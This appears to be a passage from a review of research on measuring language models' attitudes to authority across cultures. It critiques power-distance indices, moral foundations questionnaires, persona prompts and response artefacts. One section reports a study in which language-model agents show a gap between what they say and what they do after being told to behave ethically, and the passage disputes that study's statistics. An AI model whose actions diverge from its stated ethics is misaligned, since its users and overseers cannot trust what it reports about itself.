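| Claude Opus 4 | 26.1 | 42.1 | 22.1 | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
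| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.6 | 41.6 | 54.6 | 101.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 101.6 |
| Mistral Large | 16.6 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 26.6 |
| Average of the models | 34.2 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Published score | – | 40 | 68 | 54 | 58 | 77 | 80 |

Across the six countries, the rank correlation between the models' average power-distance scores and the published ones is only 0.09. France has a higher published score than Iran, yet all eight models put it lower. The table doesn't support Luther and Brown's claim that the models' answers reflected real survey data well, with lower scores for democratic countries than for non-democratic ones. India and Japan are democracies, but the models' averages for them are almost the same as those for China and Iran.

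The models seem to rate the Western countries as low in power distance and the Asian countries as high, with little variation within each group. That could be a stereotype from their training text. It could also be partly accurate, because the published scores come mainly from old surveys and French workplaces may have changed since then. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

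### Matched samples and an arbitrary constant

Hofstede designed the index to compare countries, and his rules for it exclude most of what researchers do with models. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* states that the survey is meaningful only for samples "matched for everything but culture". The survey is not meant for comparing individuals or studying a single group. A person can calculate a personal score, but it would mainly reflect their character, which nobody could separate from the influence of their culture.

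The constant C is one reason for these rules. It cancels out when researchers subtract one group's score from another's in the same study, but it makes a single score arbitrary. Luther and Brown chose C so that the midpoint between their highest and lowest scores would be 50. A model's score therefore depends on which other models they tested. If they had left GPT-4.1 out of the two-language study, the highest remaining score would have been 85.5, and the same rule would have added 7.25 points to every other model's score. In the six-country study, C was 16.6, so DeepSeek V3's score of 16.6 when the prompt named no country means only that the rest of the formula came to zero.

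Even with a better constant, the published country scores would not be a suitable comparison. In 2013, Hofstede criticised researchers who had surveyed students from seven Arab societies and were surprised that the scores differed from those of IBM employees around 1970. He wrote that surveys of new populations usually reproduce the differences between countries, but that nobody should expect them to reproduce the scores themselves. Comparing GPT-5's score of 22.5 with the American score of 40 repeats the researchers' mistake.

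The published scores and the 2013 questions may not measure the same thing. Gerlach and Eriksson gave the four questions to 22,863 people in 57 countries and calculated each country's index. The index correlated at only 0.17 with the published scores across the 51 countries that had both. Cronbach's alpha across countries was −0.71, which means that the items tended to correlate negatively with each other. The question about having two bosses, the only one of the four that resembles an original IBM item, correlated at 0.54 with the published scores. The two questions about the ideal job, which have the largest weights in the formula, each correlated at about −0.1.

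Unusual samples probably don't explain the mismatch with the published scores, because the same people's answers about obedience and independence in children matched those in the World Values Survey fairly well (a correlation of 0.65). If the index can't reproduce the published scores from the answers of thousands of people, we can learn little about a model from its failure to match them.

### Repeated runs as a sample

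Luther and Brown answer the objection about individuals by counting each high-temperature run as a respondent. This is a reasonable way to estimate a model's average answer, and it nominally meets the minimum sample size. But people vary because they have different jobs, upbringings and experiences, while runs vary because of random sampling from the same model's probabilities.

Some models' answers also hardly varied between runs. Llama 3.1's scores were 41.6 for the United States, 66.6 for Iran, India and prompts with no country, and 101.6 for Japan and China. These are exactly 25, 50 and 85 points above the constant, as one would expect if all 50 runs gave the same whole-number answers. If so, the 50 runs contain no more information than one, and the 35-point difference between India and China comes from a one-point change in the answer to one question about the ideal job.

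Five models were in both studies and received the same English instructions and questions, so comparing their scores is a rough test of whether the runs work as a sample. The table compares their scores when the prompt named no country, after adjusting both studies to the same constant.

| Model | Two-language study, 20 runs | Six-country study, 50 runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 56.4 | −1.1 |
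| DeepSeek V3.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 12.5 | −10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.5 | 15.0 | −17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3 | 33.5 | +22.3 |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3.1 each had similar scores in both studies, but GPT-4.1's scores differed by more than half the published gap between the United States and China. It had the lowest score of the five models in one study and the third highest in the other.

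Chance could explain a 22-point difference between two studies if the model's answers varied as much as people's might. If the answers to each question are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, the index has a standard error of about 14 points with 20 runs and about 9 with 50. A 22-point difference would then be unremarkable, and 20 runs would be too few to say much about the model. If the standard deviation is only half a point, the difference is almost three standard errors, and something else probably changed, such as the model version or the settings. Each study's score would then be precise, but it would not be stable from one study to the next.

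The approach works better for comparing countries within one model. The constant cancels out, and only the country's name changes in the prompt, so the samples are perfectly matched in a formal sense. The finding about France and Iran is therefore more meaningful than any model's score on its own, but it shows how models portray the two countries rather than the models' own attitude to authority.

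### Knowing about hierarchy and endorsing it

Since the prompts ask for an average person's answers, GPT-5's score of 101.2 for Iran is a prediction about Iranians, not an endorsement of hierarchy. Even without that instruction, the question about fear would not measure endorsement, because it asks how often subordinates are afraid. A woman who hates hierarchies but works for a tyrant would truthfully answer "always", which would raise the index. People can at least draw on workplaces they have seen. Luther and Brown removed the words "in your experience", which make no sense for a model, and this turned the item into a general-knowledge question about subordinates. A model might answer "usually" only because its training data contains many complaints about bosses.

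Answers to the other three items don't clearly endorse hierarchy either. Someone may want a boss she can respect because she has no patience for incompetent ones, or want to avoid having two bosses because she prefers clear instructions. The question about consultation comes closest to measuring a value, since a person who doesn't care about being consulted presumably accepts more one-sided decisions. A researcher who wants to know whether a model favours deference at work would learn more from that answer alone than from the index.

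### A correlation across sixteen languages

Some researchers use the published country scores to explain how models behave, without giving the models the survey. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, ran simulations in which ten language-model agents acted out a scripted scenario involving coercion and sexual pressure. He varied how many agents received an English instruction to behave ethically, and repeated the simulations in 16 languages. In 15 of them, a measure he calls dissociation rose as more agents received the instruction. He interprets it as a gap between what the agents say and what they do.

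Fukui then compared the size of this rise with the power-distance score of the country he associated with each language. The correlation was 0.474 (p = 0.064, 95% CI −0.028 to 0.785). He concludes that power distance predicts the depth of dissociation, and suggests that agents comply more readily with authority in languages from countries where people accept it.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, since the interval includes zero. Fukui counts the hypothesis as supported because the correlation exceeded the threshold of 0.3 he had registered in advance, but with 16 languages a correlation above 0.3 would occur by chance about one time in eight. He also chose power distance after it had performed better than individualism in an exploratory stage with the same 16 languages. The paper's abstract also reports the 0.474 figure for a different outcome, whether the instruction made the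 group's behavior better or worse.

The proposed mechanism also fits poorly with the two countries researchers compare most often. China's published score is twice that of the United States, but dissociation rose by only 0.32 in Chinese, compared with 1.40 in English.

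## Changing the language or the named country

Researchers look for national differences in a model's answers either by translating the questionnaire into a language such as Japanese or by keeping the English wording and telling the model to answer as a Japanese person. The two methods can give very different results. In Luther and Brown's power-distance study, GPT-5 scored 85.5 when an English prompt named China, but 10.8 when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country.

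Either change may alter a model's answers without making them more accurate. Suppose that people in three countries average 2, 3 and 4 on an authority scale from 1 to 5, and three models try to match them:

| | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Spread relative to people's | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Model A | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
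| Model B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| Model C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 |

Model A ranks the countries correctly but understates the differences between them, which researchers call *compression*. Model B's answers vary exactly as much as people's but in the wrong direction, and its average error is twice that of Model C, whose answers don't change with the country. A study that checked only whether the answers changed would rate Model B as highly sensitive to culture.

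### The MFQ-2 in eight languages

Aksoy ran the MFQ-2 in eight languages on four models, all of which now have successors. The statements came from the official translations by Atari's team. Aksoy machine-translated the instructions and had native speakers check them. These are the average authority scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, over 100 runs in each language:

| Model | English | French | Spanish | Russian | Arabic | Farsi | Chinese | Japanese |
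|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.68 | 3.69 | 2.43 | 4.49 | 2.72 | 3.41 | 3.35 | 3.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.80 | 3.41 | 3.44 | 3.71 | 3.73 | 3.95 | 3.51 | 4.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.94 | 3.56 | 2.86 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 2.30 | 2.66 |
| MistralNeMo 12B | 2.95 | 3.62 | 2.93 | 3.55 | 2.38 | 3.49 | 2.93 | 3.17 |

Aksoy classed the first four languages as WEIRD and the other four as non-WEIRD. GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.59 on authority in the WEIRD languages and 3.81 in the others, which fits the common expectation that non-Western cultures value authority more. The other three models averaged higher in the WEIRD languages than in the others, with 3.58 and 3.24 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3.43 and 2.75 for Llama, and 3.26 and 2.99 for MistralNeMo.

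Some of this depends on counting Russian as a WEIRD language, which is hard to justify because few people would call Russia Western or democratic. GPT-3.5-Turbo had by far its highest authority score in Russian. Moving Russian to the non-WEIRD group changes that model's averages to 3.27 for the WEIRD languages and 3.49 for the rest, which reverses the difference. MistralNeMo's difference shrinks from 0.27 to 0.06, while the differences for GPT-4o-mini and Llama remain.

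Aksoy reports all four differences as highly significant, but each test compares 400 runs with 400 other runs of the same model. Extra runs add no information about WEIRD and non-WEIRD languages in general, because there are still only four of each. If each language counts as one observation, GPT-3.5-Turbo's difference falls from 7.8 standard errors to 0.7. None of the four differences is then significant at the usual 5% level, though Llama's comes closest.

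Changing the language also seems to affect how readily a model agrees with statements of any kind. GPT-3.5-Turbo's authority score was 2.06 points higher in Russian than in Spanish, but its average over all six foundations was also 1.52 points higher, so most of the gap has little to do with authority. The translation of the answer options may contribute, since a translated version of "describes me fairly well" can easily be slightly stronger or weaker than the original.

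The absolute authority score and authority's weight relative to the other foundations can move in opposite directions. MistralNeMo's authority score was lowest in Arabic, at 2.38, but only care scored higher in that language. In English its authority score was 2.95, and both care and proportionality scored higher. A researcher could report that switching from English to Arabic makes the model less respectful of authority, based on the score, or more respectful, based on the ranking.

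The models' answers change with the language, but Aksoy's comparison with 100 people in each of six languages gives little sign that they move towards the answers of people who speak it. Aksoy's conclusion that the models adapt their moral reasoning to each language, rather than imposing English norms on all of them, would require that movement. The models were closest to people in English and deviated more in Arabic and Japanese. GPT-4o-mini's authority score did not differ significantly from people's overall, but that result pools the six languages, so a score that is too high in one can cancel out a score that is too low in another.

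### Whether the answers move towards the speakers

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models a moral foundations questionnaire in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The Chinese scores were fairly high and even across the foundations, the Hindi scores peaked on sanctity, and the English scores were lower for loyalty and authority than for care. In Russian, the models scored low on loyalty, authority and sanctity. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the opposite pattern in Aksoy's study, so using Russian doesn't consistently raise models' authority scores.

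The Russian result is provisional. Farid and colleagues note that their questionnaire scores come from an earlier set of languages and that they still have to redo the Arabic and Russian scores. They treat the questionnaire as a supplementary diagnostic because a model's direct answers to psychological questionnaires can be unreliable, and they put more weight on its judgments of concrete dilemmas.

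One of Farid and colleagues' collections of dilemmas is good for testing accuracy because native speakers of each language wrote and judged the dilemmas independently, without translation. The researchers scored how well 13 open models matched the majority judgment, with 1 as a perfect match. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. So the models' judgments changed with the language, and they agreed less with native speakers in the other languages than in English.

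Part of that gap may not be moral, because each language has its own dilemmas and some sets may be harder than others. A score of 0.32 is also lower than guessing would usually achieve on what is mostly a choice between two actions, which suggests that some models had trouble with the Hindi instructions or the required format. Still, the results don't support the idea that a model learns a community's values along with its language. The annotators had also filled in the MFQ-2, and their authority scores predicted the models' choices only in Russian, where the relationship was negative.

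In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested a single model, GPT-4o-mini, in many more languages. They used 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, each of which calls for a rating from 1 to 10 of how justifiable an action is. None of the questions is directly about respect for authority, although cheating on taxes and avoiding fares come fairly close to disobeying it. The researchers put each question to the model ten times in every language used in the survey interviews, then calculated a score for each country by weighting each language by its share of the interviews there.

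The model's answers varied substantially between languages, but the resulting country scores did not preserve national differences. Western and non-Western countries were closer together than in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model's answers matched people's answers best for English-speaking and western European countries.

The errors also depended on the subject. In almost every language, GPT-4o-mini condemned tax cheating, fare dodging and bribery more harshly than people do. On political violence, it widened the differences between countries rather than compressing them. People nearly everywhere reject such violence, but the model's answers ranged widely and often fell near the middle of the scale. This variation doesn't correspond to anything in the survey data. Vicario and colleagues describe the model as more restrictive than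 people outside the West on sexuality, abortion and euthanasia, but also as close to the Western range, which is more permissive. These descriptions can hardly both be true, so the direction of those errors is uncertain.

Translating the prompt can't distinguish countries that share a language. Interviewers in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan all used Arabic, so translation gives the three countries identical scores, however much their people's views differ. The prompt has to name the country to tell them apart.

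### Naming the country

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with the MFQ-2 for 19 countries. He used a small and a large version of each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, and ran each model 50 times per country. The human data came from Atari's team. All five Spanish-speaking countries in that data are in Latin America, so it is also questionable for Aksoy to class Spanish as WEIRD.

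People's averages differed most between countries on authority, loyalty and purity, but Llama 3.1 8B gave fairly similar authority and loyalty scores whatever the country. Münker shows this in a plot of the two smallest Llama and Mistral models, without calculating how much less the model's scores varied than people's.

In the same plot, Mistral 7B varied more from country to country than Llama did. But its answers did not differ significantly between countries on any of the six authority statements, so the extra variation was probably noise. The other five models' answers differed significantly between countries in 29 of 30 tests on authority statements, so Münker's general summary that models mostly fail to distinguish countries is too strong for authority. The tests don't measure whether the answers changed in the right direction.

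Larger models' answers weren't consistently closer to people's. The average gap fell from 3.49 to 1.04 between the small and large Mistral models, but rose from 0.82 to 1.14 for Qwen and from 1.64 to 2.01 for Llama. These figures contain an error, however, because seven of the 114 gaps for individual models and countries exceed 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. Even the ranking of the models could be misleading unless the error affects them all alike.

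Münker's figures don't support his further conclusion that the models represent Western countries better than others, since the average gap was smaller for the five African countries (1.42) than for the five European ones (1.57). The clearest geographical result is that Japan had the largest gap for five of the six models.

Newer and much more capable models do better, at least on broad values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four models the ten questions behind the cultural map for 40 countries. The models estimated what share of each country's population would choose each answer, instead of choosing one answer themselves. The paper then placed these estimates and the real survey data on the same two axes. The table shows how far each model's estimates were from the latest survey, in standardised units. On this scale, countries are on average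 0.40 from the centre of the map.

| Model | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named | Average lag behind the latest survey (years) | Share of real change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 0.68 |

Naming the country removed more than 60% of the error for every model. Across 40 very different countries, the models' answers moved closer to those of people in the named country. Earlier research that Daryani and colleagues review also suggests that naming a country can bring answers closer to that country's values, while changing the language does not consistently reduce the Western skew.

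Compression was also limited. Daryani and colleagues checked how widely all four models spread the countries on each of the two axes, and found the spread significantly too narrow in three of the eight cases. Compression was most severe for Claude Opus 4.8 on the traditional-to-secular axis, which includes the authority questions. Its countries had only 65% of their real spread there. The study doesn't report the authority answers separately, so they could be more or less compressed than the axis as a whole. The largest errors were again mostly in Asia, with Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan among the five countries the models placed least accurately.

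The models were much worse at representing change. Ten countries had moved steadily in one direction over the two decades of surveys, and the models reproduced only about half to two-thirds of that movement, as the last column shows. Six countries had reversed direction, and the four models produced a sharp reversal of reasonable size in only four of the 24 combinations of model and country. Stating the year of the latest survey in the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy. Such errors could be serious for questions about authority, because support for obedience in children has fallen sharply in Britain.

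Daryani and colleagues also infer that the models' picture of a country is several years old, because it often matches an earlier survey better than the latest one. But ordinary errors in placing a country could account for much of this apparent lag. Each country has only three or four surveys, so a model that matched one of them at random would be between 1 and 1.5 surveys behind on average. Claude was 0.97 surveys behind and GPT-5.5 was 0.89. When the researchers averaged the distances over all countries, the latest survey fit best.

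### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The cultural map can overstate how well a model knows a country's values. Political scientists have published and discussed the map for decades, so a model could have read where Sweden or Jordan belongs on it without being able to say how Swedes or Jordanians would judge anything else. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used more obscure data from their survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who had rated how appropriate 15 behaviors are in 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

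All four models severely compressed the differences between societies. For the average scenario, the spread of their estimates was 43% to 49% of the real spread. The estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter, with average correlations with the real ratings of only 0.23 to 0.33. Compression can't explain these low correlations, because shrinking every difference by the same proportion leaves a correlation unchanged. The four models combine the fault of the invented Model A above with some of the fault of Model B.

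The models' knowledge was also uneven. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues, who link vulgarity to the purity foundation, found that the models did better on behaviors that people object to as vulgar. They suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity. If so, models might also know more about famous customs of deference, such as bowing, than about whether an employee may interrupt the boss. None of the 15 behaviors tests this directly.

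The study then combined both methods, which few others do. For 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios, the researchers still named the society but asked the questions in the language of the original survey. This helped every model somewhat. The spread of GPT-5.4's estimates rose from 41% to 72% of the real figure, which removed about half of the compression, but their correlation with the real ratings only rose from 0.15 to 0.27.

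To find out whether the added variation reflected real knowledge, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of those countries' languages. For two of the models, but not the other two, the additional differences between the countries matched the survey better than the English answers had. The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia was especially clean because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between those two countries, in English or in Arabic.

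When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. This fits the Western lean that other researchers have found on the cultural map. But these default answers were closer to the models' estimates for Americans than to Americans' real ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness to the default.

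About 70% of the human respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. This weakness probably doesn't explain why the models did badly. The students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and telling GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Personas built from real answers

If a country's name gives a model too little to go on, researchers can add descriptions of people who live there. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real World Values Survey respondents' answers to the cultural-map questions into short written descriptions. They asked a model to answer 35 other survey questions as each of these people, and averaged the results to predict the country's answers. They tested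 12 models on Britain and nine countries near the edges of the map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden.

These value personas usually predicted the national averages better than prompts that named only the country or that described a person's age, education and similar traits. The improvement was greatest for countries such as Ghana, where the simpler prompts had been least accurate. Adding nationality to a value persona made little further difference, so the stated values evidently provided most of the useful information. The 35 questions include several about political authority, such as whether army rule or a strong leader who can ignore parliament would be good, and how much confidence people have in the police and the courts. The reported errors are averages over all the questions, so the improvement on the authority questions may have been larger or smaller.

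The prompts that named only the country did worse here than in the study by Daryani and colleagues. When Google's Gemma 4 31B was told to answer as the average person from a given country, its answers consistently fell short of that country's real position on the map. The choice of countries probably contributed, because any compression shows up most clearly in countries at the edges of the map, which are furthest from a model's default. The models and the way of asking also differed.

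Even with value personas, the simulated populations were too uniform. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction that keeps the average where it was:

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(k))

Here p(k) is the model's original probability for option k, r(k) is the option's number on the scale, and q(k) is the adjusted probability. T is the temperature, and β is whatever value restores the original average. Suppose a model answers the question about a strong leader, where 1 means very good and 4 very bad, and T is 2:

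| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 9% | 81% | 9% | 1% | 2.02 |
| Higher temperature only | 19% | 56% | 19% | 6% | 2.13 |
| Higher temperature with the correction | 23% | 57% | 16% | 4% | 2.02 |

The temperature correction makes simulated respondents disagree more about strong leaders without making them more hostile to such leaders on average. Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to human answers to all the other questions, which brought the spread of simulated answers much closer to that of human answers. The right amount of disagreement therefore comes from the survey data rather than from any information the model has about the country.

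The personas also depend on survey data, which limits what we can learn about models from their success. One of the cultural-map questions is about respect for authority, so a persona can state that the person wants more of it, and the model only has to infer what such a person would think of army rule. A conventional statistical model given the same answers could also make that inference, but the main comparisons are with other prompts. Each persona also replaces the model's default with a real person's stated values, so an accurate prediction for Ghana is no evidence of how the model would treat authority in a conversation with a Ghanaian user.

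## Changing the wording, the answer order or the persona

A model's answers may reasonably change when a survey is in a different language or names a country, but there is no such reason for them to change when the same options are listed in the opposite order or the question asks for its "view" instead of its "opinion". If this kind of reordering or rewording changes an authority score, the score partly reflects the questionnaire's wording and layout.

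In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind survey studies of models' cultural values: that answers stay the same when only the format changes, that a few answers predict the others, and that a prompt can steer a model towards a particular country's views. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all have successors now, but newer studies still rely on the same assumptions.

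### The order and numbering of the answers

To test the first assumption, Khan and colleagues asked models 180 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either an option's number or its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

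In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the list of answers shifted the average answers of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on the same scale, apparently because the model tended to pick options near the end. A shift of that size on all six authority items would change an MFQ-30 total by 6 points, more than the standard deviation of 4.5 among Norwegians. The usual list runs from disagreement to agreement, so a tendency to pick later options makes a model look more deferential.

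Order also matters when models compare two scenes. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of the scenes changed most of the models' moral rankings. In one set of choices by Grok 4.1 Fast, authority violations rose from fifth-worst to second-worst of the seven kinds of violation. Averaging over both orders and all levels of severity gave four of the five models a tidy ranking, but for three of those four, no single set of choices had produced that ranking. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, but its results held after the reversal at only three of the six levels of severity.

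### A reversed scale on the Norwegian questionnaire

Andersen and Dichas reversed the rating scale of the full Norwegian MFQ-30, a moral foundations questionnaire, for all six of their models. On the scale of 1 to 6, 6 was the highest rating in one run and 1 was the highest in the other. The table shows which models passed the two control statements, which have obvious answers, in each run.

| Model | Control statements, usual scale | Control statements, reversed scale | Distance from Norwegians (d²), usual scale | Distance, reversed scale |
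|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Pass | Pass | 5.42 | 2.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | Pass | Pass | 8.98 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pass (99%) | Fail (30%) | 11.59 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, NorMistral-7B, NorMistral-11B | Fail | Fail | – | – |

Qwen3-8B evidently responded more to the digits than to their meaning, although it had seemed attentive. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed in both runs, but reversing the scale still halved the distance between their scores and people's. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which run was closer to the models' actual profiles, so they averaged the scores. Averaging removes a preference for high or low digits only if the preference is equally strong in both scale directions. Reversing the scale also changes the options' numbers and positions together, so it can't show which influenced the model.

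With the usual scale, Gemma 4 scored 22.1 on authority, almost exactly the Norwegian average of 22.0, and 24.2 on loyalty, compared with 21.6. But it scored 34.7 on both care and fairness, where Norwegians average about 27. Its authority score was therefore 12.6 points below its care and fairness scores, compared with a gap of about 5 among Norwegians. Judging by the averages of the two runs, reversing the scale lowered Gemma's care and fairness scores by about three points each, which probably explains much of its improvement.

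The three models that failed had authority scores near the human average because that average is close to the middle of the scale. A model that assigns equal probability to all six digits for every statement has an expected rating of 3.5 and a total of 21 for every foundation. That total is one point below the Norwegian average on authority and 0.6 below it on loyalty. People score care and fairness further from the middle, so a model that ignores the statements is easier to detect from those scores than from its authority score.

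The pass mark hardly affects which models fail, because no model in any of the runs with separate statements had a pass rate between 37.2% and 93.8%. But passing shows only that a model distinguishes an obviously important consideration from an irrelevant one, not that it weighs a soldier's duty carefully.

### A model that agrees with everything

All six authority items in the MFQ-30 are worded so that a higher rating means more support for authority. None is a reversed statement, such as "Children should learn to question authority", that a supporter of authority would reject. The other four foundations have the same weakness. A model that gave every item the top rating would get the maximum authority score, and that score would look the same as a devoted authoritarian's.

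A milder tendency to agree, which psychologists call acquiescence, is harder to notice. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate it from a respondent's view with a simple equation. Without its term for random noise, it is:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b

Here m is the middle of the scale, θ is the respondent's view, and b is the lean towards high answers. The sign k is 1 for a statement that supports authority and −1 for one that opposes it. Take a model that mildly rejects authority (θ = 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6) but leans towards agreement by 1.5 points:

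| | Statements for authority | Statements against authority |
|---|---|---|
| View alone | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| View and lean together | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The MFQ-30 contains only the first kind of statement. On it, the model's authority total would be 24 instead of 15, so a model sceptical of authority would score higher than the average Norwegian. If the questionnaire had both kinds, a researcher could recover the model's view by halving the difference between the two averages and adding the scale's midpoint: (4.0 − 6.0) / 2 + 3.5 = 2.5.

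The lean distorts the relative weight of authority less, because it also raises the ratings for care and fairness and so cancels out, but this fails near the top of the scale. If the same model would rate care and fairness at 5 without the lean, the lean can add only one point before those ratings reach the maximum of 6, and their gap with authority shrinks from 2.5 to 2.0. This limit matters in practice because GPT-4o Mini's average rating for care in the study by Costa and colleagues was 5.00, the maximum possible on that study's scale.

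Meyer and colleagues measured this lean in 56 models with a 300-item personality questionnaire that has both kinds of statement. People who agree that they worry tend to disagree that they keep their cool, so their average answers to the two kinds correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82, while the models' correlated positively, between 0.61 and 0.81. The lean accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number to every statement. Proprietary models leaned less than open ones but still more than people on average.

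Those percentages describe variation between models, not how much of any one model's score is bias. If post-training gives models similar personalities, they differ little in reality, and even a moderate lean will account for most of the variation in their scores. The study covers personality and attitudes to risk rather than moral values, but it shows that the lean is common enough to check for. Researchers can't do that with the MFQ-30 unless they add new items.

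Models can also be biased towards answering "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this bias in an earlier generation of models in English, German and Polish, whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. Counting "yes" answers to pro-authority statements would then understate a model's support for authority. Because response bias can raise or lower a score depending on the model and format, researchers can't correct every score by subtracting the same amount.

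### Forced choices and small changes of wording

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) raised the problem of forced answers earlier, using the Political Compass Test. Answers to its 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", place a respondent on an economic axis and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had instructed models to choose one of the options. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the one that answered most often failed to choose an option about a quarter of the time.

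They then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to take a clear position in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, and neither switched the other way on any. On the social axis, 84.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69.2% of Mistral's were from authoritarian to libertarian. Multiple choice may therefore have made these old models look more favourable to authority than their free-text answers did. A tendency to agree with propositions would have the same effect.

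Khan and colleagues found that a neutral option can remove an apparent preference. An earlier study had used forced choices to conclude that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally. When the researchers added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

The agreement half of the MFQ-30 has no neutral option. A model that would otherwise answer neutrally on its three authority statements must choose between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree", which score 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Choosing 3 rather than 2 on all three raises the model's average authority score by half a point. The average gap between people and the 15 models tested by Costa and colleagues was only 0.2. The World Values Survey does allow "don't mind" about greater respect for authority, so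 the same model could appear to take a side on the MFQ-30 but not on the World Values Survey.

Rewording the request can affect answers as much as changing the options, as Nguyen and Ahmad found when they changed the tone of their prompts. Röttger and colleagues replaced a question about how GPT-3.5 "perceives" a proposition with an instruction to state its opinion. The model's score on the social axis moved from −1.9 to −4.4, making it look much more libertarian. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded the propositions themselves, which shifted four models' scores in English by 0.9 to 2.5 points on the economic axis. The rewording also removed an apparent 2.1-point difference between GPT-3.5's Spanish and English answers, so some differences between languages may come from the wording of one translation.

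Many of the changes in answers are small, however. *The Generation Gap* (2024) tested models on 249 World Values Survey questions with eight versions of the prompt. The answers were inconsistent for 56.3% of the questions, but for 95.5% of them, more than half the answers were on the same option or the one next to it. This is reassuring on a ten-point scale, but less so for the question about respect for authority, which has only three options, with "don't mind" next to both of the others.

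Wording affects people's answers too, but not in the same way. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that none of nine early models reproduced all the known human biases, and that all nine changed their answers after alterations that do not affect people's answers. A correction that works for human surveys may therefore fail on a model.

### Personas

Unlike a new layout, a persona is supposed to change the answers. Costa and colleagues had 15 models play 100 characters and answer all 30 MFQ items ten times as each character. Their measure of *moral robustness* is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings of the same item. *Moral susceptibility* is the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings for an item, averaged over the items. The table gives both standard deviations for the authority items alone, in points on the scale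 from 0 to 5.

| Model | Spread when one character repeats an item | Spread between characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.13 | 1.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

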